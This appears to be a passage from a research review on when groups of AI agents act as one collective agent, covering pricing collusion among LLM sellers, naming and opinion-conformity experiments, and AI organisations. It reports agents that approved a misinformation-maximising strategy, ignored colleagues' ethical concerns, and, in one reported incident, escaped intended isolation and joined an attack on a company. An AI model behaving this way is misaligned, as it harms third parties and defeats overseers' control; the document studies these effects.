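- Make the change in the detailed model, let the sellers respond, and summarise the result.
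- Translate the change into the simple model, and let the owner respond.

The simple model is valid if both routes give the same answer for every change that the translation covers, and also when nothing changes. If chance plays a part, the two routes must give the same probabilities. A valid model must therefore fit past prices well and also correctly predict what would happen if somebody intervened.

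In this framework, an agent is a part of a model that has some goal and adopts a strategy that is best for that goal, however the other parts are set. A group is a collective agent if a valid model of it contains one such agent in place of the members. Jørgensen and colleagues ask only whether treating the group as one rational agent predicts what it does. They therefore don't require the members to share intentions or even to know about each other, and can leave the exclusion argument aside.

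A common goal is not enough to make a group a collective agent. In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent in charge of both choices would choose 1 for both. The pair counts as a collective agent if each member chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice, so whether a group qualifies depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

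### An actor and a critic

Conversely, a pair can pursue a goal that neither member has. Many systems that learn by trial and error consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's goal is accuracy, so it does equally well by correctly predicting a large reward or none. The actor's goal is to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. Together they pursue reward, although getting it is not the goal of either one.

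In the version that Jørgensen and colleagues analyse, the actor chooses action 0 or 1, the action affects which of two states the world enters, and the state affects the chance of a reward. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0.

1. The critic works out the chance of a reward for each action. For action 0 it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and for action 1 it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.
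2. The actor picks the action with the higher prediction, action 1.
3. Now swap the rewards, so that state 0 is the good one. The predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0.

A simpler model has one agent and no critic. The agent chooses whichever action makes a reward more likely, and it picks the same action before and after the swap. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all values of these probabilities, so the pair is a collective agent whose goal is the reward.

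This explains why the system behaves as if it had an incentive to influence the state of the world, even though a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has one. In the simpler model of the pair, the incentive is obvious because the state determines the chance of a reward. Zachary Kenton and co-authors had already proposed that model in 2023, but without an argument for it. It is the right model for working out whether the system will interfere with the world, but repairing the system's predictions requires the model that includes the critic.

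### Countries that vote on pollution

Real groups will rarely fit a single-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely a group fits. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefits from pollution at home, with diminishing returns, and is harmed by total world pollution. They then made pollution less attractive to citizens by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed each new outcome treating every citizen as a player.

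The group-level model contained only the five countries, each with preferences of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned to translate 1,000 changes in citizens' preferences into five changes in countries' preferences. The baseline predicted that the changes would have no effect. The table gives average errors on 500 new sets of changes, summed over the countries.

| Voting rule | Reduction in error | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents |
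|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total benefit. The sum of the citizens' preferences has the same form as one citizen's preferences, so the country is a rational agent by construction. The 95.0% therefore measures how well the network learned the translation.

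The result for median voting is more informative because it was not guaranteed. Median voting probably works because the median is always close to what some citizen in the middle wants. If a tax changes who that citizen is, the new middle citizen wants nearly the same thing, at least in countries of about 100 people or more. Each country also votes on a single number, so it avoids the inconsistencies of the discursive dilemma.

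Under a random dictator rule, where one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country, treating the country as an agent predicts worse than assuming no effect. But the draw is unpredictable, and the baseline's error is nearly four times as high as under the other rules. The simulation also used a single predicted level, whereas the formal definition compares probabilities. The failure therefore counts against modelling such a country as an agent with fixed preferences. A model in which the country's preferences are drawn at random might do better.

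### Members whose rules never change

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency in some groups. If every member follows a fixed strategy, which stays the same whatever happens to payoffs or to anyone else's strategy, then the group is at most a trivial agent, meaning one whose own strategy never changes either. The proof needs two further conditions:

- Every change that one could make in the group-level model must correspond to some possible change in the detailed model.
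- The summary must not lose any of the information that the group acts on.

How we summarise a situation affects whether an agent's behaviour seems to change. Suppose an agent matches its rival's last price, and we record that price only as "high" or "low". If the rival lowers its price from 5 to 4.5, and both count as "high", the agent appears to respond differently to the same situation, although its rule hasn't changed.

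A fixed strategy can still react to what it observes. A matcher copies its rival's last price, but it would do so whatever happened to costs or demand. Two matchers can therefore hold the monopoly price forever and still form at most a trivial collective agent. The same is true of two Q-learners whose tables are fixed after training, even if those tables contain punishments.

Language models are harder to classify. The prompts in Fish and colleagues' experiment include the product's cost, so a model with fixed weights may charge more when that cost rises. This counts as a new strategy if we treat the prompt as part of what defines the seller's strategy, but not if we treat it as something the seller observes.

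### Two sellers or one monopolist

The theory suggests testing a pair of sellers who both charge 5 by changing costs or demand and seeing whether their prices move as a single owner's would. The calculations below illustrate the idea in the two-seller market, though Jørgensen and colleagues did not study pricing.

| Change | One owner of both products | Two competing sellers | Two matchers that opened at 5 |
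|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 5 | 3.33 and 3.33 | 5 and 5 |
| Both sellers' unit costs rise from 0 to 1 | 5.5 and 5.5 | 4 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| Only the first seller's unit cost rises to 1 | 5.5 and 5 | 3.87 and 3.47 | 5 and 5 |
| Each product's demand rises by 2 units at every price | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 | 5 and 5 |

The matchers look exactly like a monopolist until something changes. The difference then shows because a monopolist looks for the most profitable price, while the matchers only stay at a high one.

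A cost increase that affects only one seller is especially useful because competing sellers respond to it differently from a single owner of both products. When the first seller's cost rises, a rival raises its own price a little because its competitor is now more expensive. An owner of both products has the same reason to raise the second price, but doing so would send some customers back to the first product, where each sale now earns less. In this market the two effects cancel out, so the owner leaves the second price unchanged.

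### What the test lets through

The definition of an agent is very permissive. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything at all maximises a constant goal, one that is equally satisfied by every outcome. That is why they distinguish trivial agents from the rest. But the distinction doesn't exclude much, as the competing sellers in the table show. Call their prices p and r, and set costs to zero. Competing sellers charge exactly what a single agent would charge if it wanted to maximise

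10(p + r) − 2p² − 2r² + pr.

The formula for joint profit is the same, with 2pr in place of pr. If we add 2 × cost × price for each seller, and replace the 10 with the new figure when demand changes, the match still holds for every row of the table. So two sellers who compete as hard as they can are also a nontrivial collective agent. We therefore can't infer anything about collusion from the fact that a pair is a collective agent until we know its goal, and the goal that would indicate collusion is joint profit.

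Even a pair that seems to pursue joint profit may not be colluding in the sense most economists mean. One example is the sellers who misjudge demand because their past prices rose and fell together. Each believes that it sells 10 − p units at a price of p. If both sellers' costs rise to 1, each calculates a best price of 5.5, which is what a monopolist would charge, and sells the 4.5 units it expected. If only the first seller's cost rises, they charge 5.5 and 5, as a monopolist would, at least until the first seller notices that it sells only 4 units rather than 4.5.

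Jørgensen and colleagues could accept this verdict, since their account concerns behaviour and not the reasons for it. The monopoly model is then a good one for forecasting how a tax will affect prices. But it leaves out whether a seller would gain by undercutting, which is the most important fact for someone who wants to bring prices down.

### Which changes to allow

The right level also depends on which changes the model is meant to cover. The actor and critic behave like one reward-seeking agent when the world changes. But if someone alters the critic so that it always predicts more reward for action 0, the actor will choose action 0 even when action 1 is better, and the single-agent model will be wrong. The proof still holds, because the translation covers changes to the action, the state and the reward, but not to the critic.

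Something similar happens with two sellers who keep the price at 5 by threatening to charge 3.33 after any cut. Suppose somebody forces the first seller to charge 3.75. A single owner of both products would lower the second price to 4.38 to maximize their combined profit, but the rival carries out its threat and charges 3.33. If forced cuts count, the pair does not behave like one monopolist. However, the formal definition merges the two sellers into one decision-maker and translates only changes that set both sellers' strategies. A change forced on one seller has no counterpart in the simple model, so it can't count against that model.

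Calvano and colleagues found punishment among Q-learners by forcing one of them to cut its price. A forced cut shows what keeps the pair's prices high, whereas changes in cost and demand show what the pair as a whole responds to.

The framework also describes agents that have settled into an equilibrium, and Jørgensen and colleagues note that it doesn't naturally cover agents that are still learning. Banchio and Mantegazza's sellers, whose prices can keep cycling between high and low, are therefore outside its scope.

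Jørgensen and colleagues think that limits on the permitted changes have to come from the context rather than the definition. This looks like a gap, since anyone who wants to find a collective agent could permit only changes under which the group would pass the test for agency. A pluralist can answer that the permitted changes depend on the question being asked. A forecaster needs a model that is right about the changes she expects, and a regulator needs one that is right about the changes he can make.

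In law, the number of AI agents involved in an event depends on the purpose of counting them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve a household's internet connection. The copies work with other companies' models, and one or more of the systems uses a defence contractor's network without permission. To hold people responsible, a court has to connect each action to the human behind it, which the paper calls thin identity. To deter the AI systems themselves, the court has to find stable units with coherent goals, because a penalty can influence only a unit that has something to lose. The paper calls this thick identity. Two sellers with different owners count as two under thin identity, even if they price exactly like one monopolist.

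## Whether tests of single agents predict the group

None of the four views implies that testing agents in isolation will predict how a group of them will behave. A test without a rival can't measure how a seller responds to a rival's price cut or reveal the errors that arise when sellers learn at the same time.

The incentive and learning views both imply that the agents' response rules and the interaction structure are enough to predict the group's behaviour, although on the learning view we may have to follow the agents' learning step by step. Most defenders of group-level explanation agree. But if some facts about groups were truly irreducible, these predictions should sometimes fail even when we know all the rules and the structure. Pluralists expect that a simple model of the group will sometimes predict its behaviour as well as a full account of its members.

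The clearest evidence comes from language models that choose names or opinions instead of prices. These choices are simple enough that researchers can measure a single agent's response rule, work out how a group following it would behave, and compare that with how groups do behave.

### A name that no agent preferred

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a group comes to share a name for something. Each group consists of 24 copies of one language model. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same set of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists its last five encounters and contains an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, and nothing rewards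 the group as a whole for agreeing.

Groups of all four models tested agreed on a letter anyway. An agent nearly always repeats its letter after matching its partner, and usually switches to its partner's letter after failing to match. A letter that becomes slightly more common therefore produces more matches, which makes it spread.

It is harder to explain which letter wins. Like the pricing game, this game has many equilibria, and incentives don't favour any of them because agreement on any letter earns the same payoff. Yet some letters won far more often than the expected rate of about one time in ten. The order of the list can't be the cause, because the program shuffled it for each agent at every encounter.

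In a version with the whole alphabet, the agents' initial preferences explained the groups' choice. Agents with no memory overwhelmingly chose A, and the groups settled on A. With the ten-letter list, which left out A, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference when they had no memory, yet their groups still favoured particular letters.

A small preference among ten letters is easy to miss, so a version with only two letters, Q and M, gives better evidence. Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first choices, which is consistent with chance, but groups of Llama 3.1 agents still favoured M.

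Ashery and colleagues traced the cause to what the model does after two encounters. The table gives the chance that it copies its last partner's letter.

| What happened in the two encounters | If the last partner chose M | If the last partner chose Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failed twice | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Matched, then failed | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Failed, then matched | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Matched twice | 0.999 | 0.989 |

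The two memories in each row are identical except that Q and M are swapped. A model that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both columns. But after two failures, Llama 3.1 copies its partner 85% of the time when the partner chose M, and only 45% of the time when the partner chose Q.

At this stage the eight memories are about equally likely, so we can average over them. On average, the model chooses M in its third encounter 56.3% of the time, and nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50% comes from the top row. The extra choices of M lead to more matches on M, which the agents then repeat, so the imbalance grows until the group agrees.

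Ashery and colleagues conclude that it is hard to deduce the group's bias from isolated agents. This is true if "isolated" means that the agent has never played, because it then has none of these memories. But the table describes how a single model responds to each memory, so researchers can fill it in without observing a group. In terms of the three meanings of an individual-level explanation, the test of isolated agents fails to predict the group's bias, but the cause is in the rule by which each agent responds to its memories.

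First choices are also a poor guide to how long a convention will last. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the convention. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on Q switched to M without any added agents.

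### How the size of the group matters

An agent that remembers up to five encounters with two possible words can have 1,365 different memories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, wrote each of these memories into a prompt and recorded how likely the model was to choose each word. This gave them a complete response rule in the form of a table with a row for each memory, like a trained Q-learner's. They could simulate groups of thousands of agents because each agent only had to look up its choice in the table.

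They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words likely to reveal social bias. In groups of 24, interaction amplified some of the models' initial preferences. For example, Llama and GPT-4o agents that initially preferred "Mexican" to "American" settled on "Mexican" even more often than expected from their first choices. Interaction also created preferences where there had been none, as with "African" over "White", and reversed others. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups agreed on "gay".

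Testing agents alone doesn't reliably predict the group's behaviour, even when we know which agents meet. If each agent had one fixed bias, as in a standard model of the naming game, we could calculate the group's behaviour from the agents' first choices. Groups based on Phi-4, a Microsoft model, came closest to this calculation but still departed from it strongly for five of the eleven pairs. For "her" and "his", the four models began with almost the same preference, yet two settled on "her" and two on "his".

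Small groups can also be a poor guide to larger ones. The Llama agents' preference for "straight" reversed only in groups of six or more, so a test with two agents would have wrongly predicted the result for six. In general, one word won more reliably as the group grew, until it won every time. Some combinations of model and words did so with only two agents, while others needed about 10,000.

This is because luck matters less in a large group. Suppose each agent independently chooses M with probability 0.563, the figure from the two-letter game. M will then have a majority about 74% of the time in a group of 25, and practically always in a group of 1,001. A small group may therefore settle on the less favoured word after a few lucky matches, but a group of thousands is very unlikely to.

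Here, having thousands of agents makes it easier to find a shortcut that replaces the simulation. Once luck averages out, we only need to follow the share of agents that hold each memory. Write x_k for the share with memory k. It changes at the rate

(sum over all i and j of x_i × x_j × P_k(i, j)) − x_k

where P_k(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The sum counts the agents that arrive at memory k, and the last term counts those that leave it. Flint and colleagues used this equation to work out whether agreement on a word is stable, meaning that it returns after a small disturbance. In most cases, either only agreement on the favoured word was stable, or agreement on both words was and groups that started without memories ended at the favoured one. For "less" and "more", neither agreement was stable for Llama, and large simulated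 groups of Llama agents did fail to agree.

Most of these results come from agents that follow the measured tables, so they can't show by themselves that the tables predict real groups. Flint and colleagues checked this by running groups in which the language model made every choice. They tested three combinations of model and word pair, with 20 or 50 runs for each group size, and the results were close to the simulated ones. Three cases are not many, but they include the reversal from "straight" to "gay", which the members' response rules predicted even though it might seem that such an outcome could not be predicted from single agents.

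### Opinions that members disfavour and the group keeps

Sometimes a much shorter description of the members is enough to predict the group's behaviour. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) used a response rule with only two numbers to predict whether a group can get stuck on an opinion that its members disfavour.

They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as cats versus dogs. In a group of 50, the program repeatedly picks one agent at random, shows it the current opinions of the other 49, and asks which opinion it supports. The agents have no memory, even of their own previous answers.

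Call the opinions A and B, and let m be the number of agents that support A minus the number that support B, divided by the size of the group. So m is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if everyone supports B. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for almost all models and opinions, the probability that an agent chooses A is close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures its bias toward A. An agent with h = 0.2 treats an even split as an unbiased agent would treat a 60–40 majority for A. (Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.)

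With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent shown an even split picks A with probability P = ½[tanh(0.4) + 1] ≈ 0.69. Anyone who tested these agents with balanced information would conclude that they favour A.

Now suppose about 94% of the group supports B, so m is −0.87. The formula gives P = 0.06, so each agent the program asks picks B about 94% of the time. This matches B's existing share of support, so on average the split does not change, and the group stays with the opinion its members disfavour.

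To find every point where a group can rest, note that the average answer, counting A as 1 and B as −1, is 2P(m) − 1. This equals tanh(β(m + h)), so the group rests when

m = tanh(β(m + h)).

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the solutions are about 0.98, −0.43 and −0.87. The middle one is a tipping point. The group settles on B if more than about 72% of its members support B at the start, and otherwise it moves to A.

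A stronger bias brings the two negative solutions closer together until they meet and disappear, and the group then always returns to A. At the point where they meet, the curve tanh(β(m + h)) just touches the straight line m, so its slope is 1. The slope of tanh is 1 minus its square, and at a resting point its value is m, which gives

β(1 − m²) = 1, or m = −√(1 − 1/β).

Putting this back into the resting condition and solving for h gives the limit:

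h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh reverses tanh. For β = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The example has h = 0.2, so it lies inside the limit. If β is 1 or less, agents follow the majority too weakly for the group to get stuck at all.

The group's opinion can differ from the isolated preference by much more than in this example. With β = 4 and h = 0.5, an agent facing an even split picks A 98% of the time, but a group in which almost everyone supports B can remain that way.

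Strictly, the calculation applies only to very large groups. In a group of 50, an unusual run of choices will eventually push the group past its tipping point, and close to the limit this may happen soon. De Marzo and colleagues therefore call these states metastable, meaning long-lived but not necessarily permanent.

The simulations show the same pattern. Agents based on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved toward "gender self-identification". When 70% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", some groups settled on it and others on the alternative. When 90% did, virtually all groups stayed with it. When agents based on the same model chose between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups moved to "renewable energy" from every starting point.

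More than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B fell inside the limit, as did about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the limit, De Marzo and colleagues chose 20 random pairs for each model and started ten groups per pair with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The limit distinguished well between pairs whose groups stayed on that side and pairs whose groups returned to the favoured side.

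This is good evidence for the pluralist view as well as for reduction. The two numbers describe how one agent responds, but the model can predict the group without tracking which agent holds which opinion, because every agent follows the same rule and sees everyone else.

Five versions of the prompt all produced the S-shaped curve, but the fitted β and h varied with the wording, enough to move some pairs across the limit. In larger groups, β tended to stay the same or rise, and the bias tended to shrink. A rule measured with a list of 20 opinions may therefore be slightly wrong for agents that see 500.

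### Group memory without individual memory

De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which support the same opinion whatever the others do. In one experiment, a group of 50 Gemma agents supported gender self-identification until 35 stubborn agents joined and brought them to the opposite opinion. The 50 kept that opinion after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between renewable energy and a similar alternative, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

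They then gradually changed the number of stubborn agents, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. With the same number of stubborn agents on the same side, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had influenced it earlier. So the group's opinion carried information about its past, although no agent remembered anything and the models' weights never changed.

In a sense, this fact belongs to the group and to none of its members, since no single agent's opinion is a reliable record of what happened. The information is in the agents' current opinions, which the program shows to each agent before it answers. Two matchers keep a price of 5 in much the same way, because each copies it from the other. Someone who knows the response rule and the present opinions can predict what the group will do next without knowing anything else about its past. De Marzo and colleagues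 calculated from β and h how many stubborn agents it would take to tip a group, and the observed numbers were close to the calculated ones.

### AI organisations and single agents

Choosing a letter is very different from the work that companies give to teams of language models. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which agents have different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal. It compared each team with a single copy of the same model that did the task alone.

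In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents built software. One team built a system to recommend news from a collection that included fake stories, and another built one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

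A language model graded the proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics grades used principles from the constitution that Anthropic, Claude's developer, uses to train its models. The software's ethics score depended on how much misinformation it recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than the single agents on business goals but averaged 2.9 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused the task more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but a gap of 2.3 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also rated the organisations' proposals less ethical, though by a smaller margin than the automatic grader.

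The transcripts suggest two causes. First, a manager divided the task into parts, and the agents given narrow parts, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole. Second, for the news system, single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams usually built systems without explicit safeguards.

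The other cause was poor coordination. Some consultancy agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had developed a more balanced method, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

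These transcripts make it plausible that response rules and interaction structure explain the group's behaviour, but they don't test that explanation. Shen and colleagues gave the single agent the whole task, so it saw the ethical problem that an agent working only on financial projections might never see. A more informative test would give one agent only the projections, with the same instructions it would get in the organisation. If it still ignored the ethical problem, the tester would have found part of the cause without building a team. Predicting the final proposal would be harder, because the agents also changed who communicated with whom.

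Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and connections. The gap between organisations and single agents did not depend strongly on any of these, and depended more on the choice of model. The table shows how much lower organisations scored on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
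| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared for the consultancy and for sepsis treatment. For news recommendation, single agents and organisations improved by the same amount, so the gap did not change. The two GPT models in the study mostly showed no gap, but their results are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its organisations less effective than single agents.

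### What a test of single agents has to include

These experiments may suggest, but don't prove, that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, uses the studies of De Marzo and of Shen to argue that aligning individual agents isn't enough. But he concedes that such studies define alignment in different ways, and that none establishes that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

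De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split, so a group of agents that favour cats is misaligned when it settles on dogs. Shen and colleagues measure how well the work follows a set of ethical principles. Their single agents followed those principles better than the organisations did, but each agent might not have followed them in every role. An agent that overlooks harm to patients whenever someone asks it only to cut costs has a fault of its own, even if the usual tests miss it.

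So the experiments don't show that faultless agents can form a faulty group. The earthquake example from Carichon and colleagues, in which faithful agents distribute aid unfairly, comes closer, but it is hypothetical. One could also define a perfectly aligned agent as one that responds well to every possible message and majority. It would be much less surprising if such agents formed well-behaved groups, but testing an agent in isolation couldn't establish whether it meets that standard.

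The experiments show that tests of isolated agents can predict a group's behaviour badly, while measured response rules combined with the interaction structure often predict it well. The rules predicted the group's choice in all three of the naming games that Flint and colleagues checked, and they predicted fairly well which opinions a group could get stuck on. Neither study found unexplained behaviour that would suggest irreducible facts about the group. Nobody has yet made a comparable prediction for the AI organisations.

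Such a prediction also depends on knowing how the agents actually interact, which may differ from what the designers intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another in July 2026 although they were meant to be isolated, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

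Pricing agents are harder to test than agents that choose words. When Fish and colleagues had a model price as a monopolist, they learned whether it could find a profitable price, but not how it would respond to a rival's price cut. To find that out, a researcher could put invented price histories in the prompt and record the price the model sets next, much as Flint and colleagues did with invented memories. For an agent that continues to learn, the researcher would also have to measure how each new experience changes its pricing rule.

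The main obstacle to predicting the group from tests of single agents is the number of possible histories. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues could face only 225. With the same 15 prices, a language model that sees 100 periods of both sellers' prices could face 225^100, which is too many to test. A prediction would have to rely on a short summary of the history, as the opinion model relies on m. Fish and colleagues' regression on recent prices is one such summary, but it can't separate punishment from ordinary competition.

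## What happens when members are replaced

Replacing a seller is another way to find out what a high price depends on. If a responder replaces one of the two matchers that hold the monopoly price of 5, both prices gradually fall to 3.33, so the high price depended on the seller that left. If the replacement is another matcher that starts by copying the last price it sees, the price stays at 5. We can then replace the other original seller in the same way, and the price still stays at 5 with neither original seller present.

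If a price survives many replacements, a group-level description is somewhat useful, because we can predict the price without knowing who the sellers are. The price is still reducible, because the newcomers' rules and what they see explain it. A seller may also take its behaviour to a new market. If it responds to any price below 5 by charging 3.33 forever, it will respond to a new rival the same way, so the threat belongs to that seller even if the high price doesn't survive the move.

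A newcomer can differ from its predecessor in its response rule, its memory or both. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy of the same program changes only the memory. Most studies, however, compare markets that had different members from the start, rather than replacing a member of a running market. These comparisons show whether high prices form, but not whether they would survive a replacement.

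### German petrol stations

When a petrol station adopts pricing software, a program takes over pricing from a person. Stephanie Assad and co-authors studied this change in Germany and found that margins rose by 28%, but only after both stations in a local market had adopted the software.

This is evidence against the simplest individual-level explanation, that the software just finds better prices, since a lone adopter would then have gained too. But both the incentive view and the learning view can explain why one adopter wasn't enough, because threats work only if the rival responds to them, and sellers mislead each other only if both are adjusting their prices.

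Assad and co-authors had to infer from price data which stations had adopted pricing software. A new manager who changes prices more often might be mistaken for software. If such mistakes are random, they mostly make the difference between markets with one adopter and markets with two harder to see. A local change that affects both stations is a more serious problem. For example, a new housing estate might lead both to change prices more often and let both charge more, which would look like two adoptions followed by higher margins. Prices alone also can't show whether the two stations bought the same program, which matters on the learning view because identical programs are more likely to move together.

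One member that differs from the rest can also push prices up. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, prices rise for all of them.

### Sellers with different aims and information

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* starts with a model that uses the same permanent punishment as the earlier two-seller example, but lets each seller charge only an agreed high price or the competitive price. Its demand formula covers the two-seller market used here. Working through the model for that market, both sellers will keep to a price of p only if each has a discount factor δ of at least

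0.3p − 1.

This is 0.5 for a price of 5 and 0.2 for a price of 4. The earlier figure of 0.53 for a price of 5 was for an undercutter who could pick 3.75 instead of 3.33. The less patient seller therefore limits the price both can sustain. If it cares only about the current period, no price above 3.33 can last.

Information has a similar effect in the model. Suppose a seller notices its rival's price cut with probability ρ. The rival will keep to a price of 5 only if its δ is at least 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 when the seller notices every cut and 0.67 when it notices half of them. The better-informed seller is more tempted to cut, because its rival is less likely to notice.

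The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 and the demand formula of Calvano and colleagues. Each agent's prompt specified how much to value future profit. There were ten runs of each kind. A run stopped once the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. The last column is a price index, calculated from the competitive and monopoly prices for the actual number of sellers.

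| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | about 0% | 0 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| One sees the rival's prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 1.00 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 0.42 |
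| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | 0.26 |

The percentages make collusion among four or five sellers look weaker than it was, because they use the two-seller competitive price of $1.47 as the baseline for every market. The competitive price falls to about $1.33 with four sellers and $1.31 with five. Four sellers therefore charged about 23% more than their own competitive price, a markup similar to that of two sellers. Three sellers reached their monopoly price of $2.00, which is also a round number.

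Differences in patience and information lowered prices, as the model predicts, but not by the predicted amounts. With one impatient seller, the price should have been competitive. In a typical run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60, although a price of about $1.55 would have earned the impatient seller the most in a single period. It therefore gave up some single-period profit, the only profit it was prompted to value. Its training may discourage hard undercutting, or the run may have stopped before its price had finished falling.

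In the information experiment, the better-informed seller did undercut the other, typically charging $1.55 against $1.60. Yet at δ = 0.95, a price of 5 is possible in the model's two-seller market even if the less informed seller notices only 6% of cuts. In the experiment, that seller could still see its own sales fall.

The learning view also predicts low prices here, because in Wu and Zeevi's model one informed seller is enough to make the market competitive. A better test would use two sellers that can't see each other's prices, a pairing the study didn't include. The incentive view predicts low prices for that pair because neither could reliably detect a price cut, but under the learning view they might settle near the monopoly price.

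A smaller check with GPT-5 mini shows why a lower price needn't mean weaker collusion. Two patient sellers averaged $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92, which is best for the sellers. The average fell to $2.00 when one seller was impatient and to $2.09 when one couldn't see the other's prices. Because these averages are closer to the monopoly price, they would be more profitable if both sellers charged them. The profit gain would be 0.96 with mixed patience and 0.83 with mixed information, but only about 0.14 for the patient pair.

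### Markets with four different models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* varied the models themselves. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods, using the cheapest current models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. In the two-model markets, each model ran two of the four sellers. Each combination had 20 runs. The table gives the average profit gain over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if at most five of those periods contained a price change.

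| Market | Profit gain | Average of the members' single-model markets | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |
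| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |

GPT's sellers charged an average of 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, so they lost customers. Their negative figure therefore doesn't mean that they competed hard.

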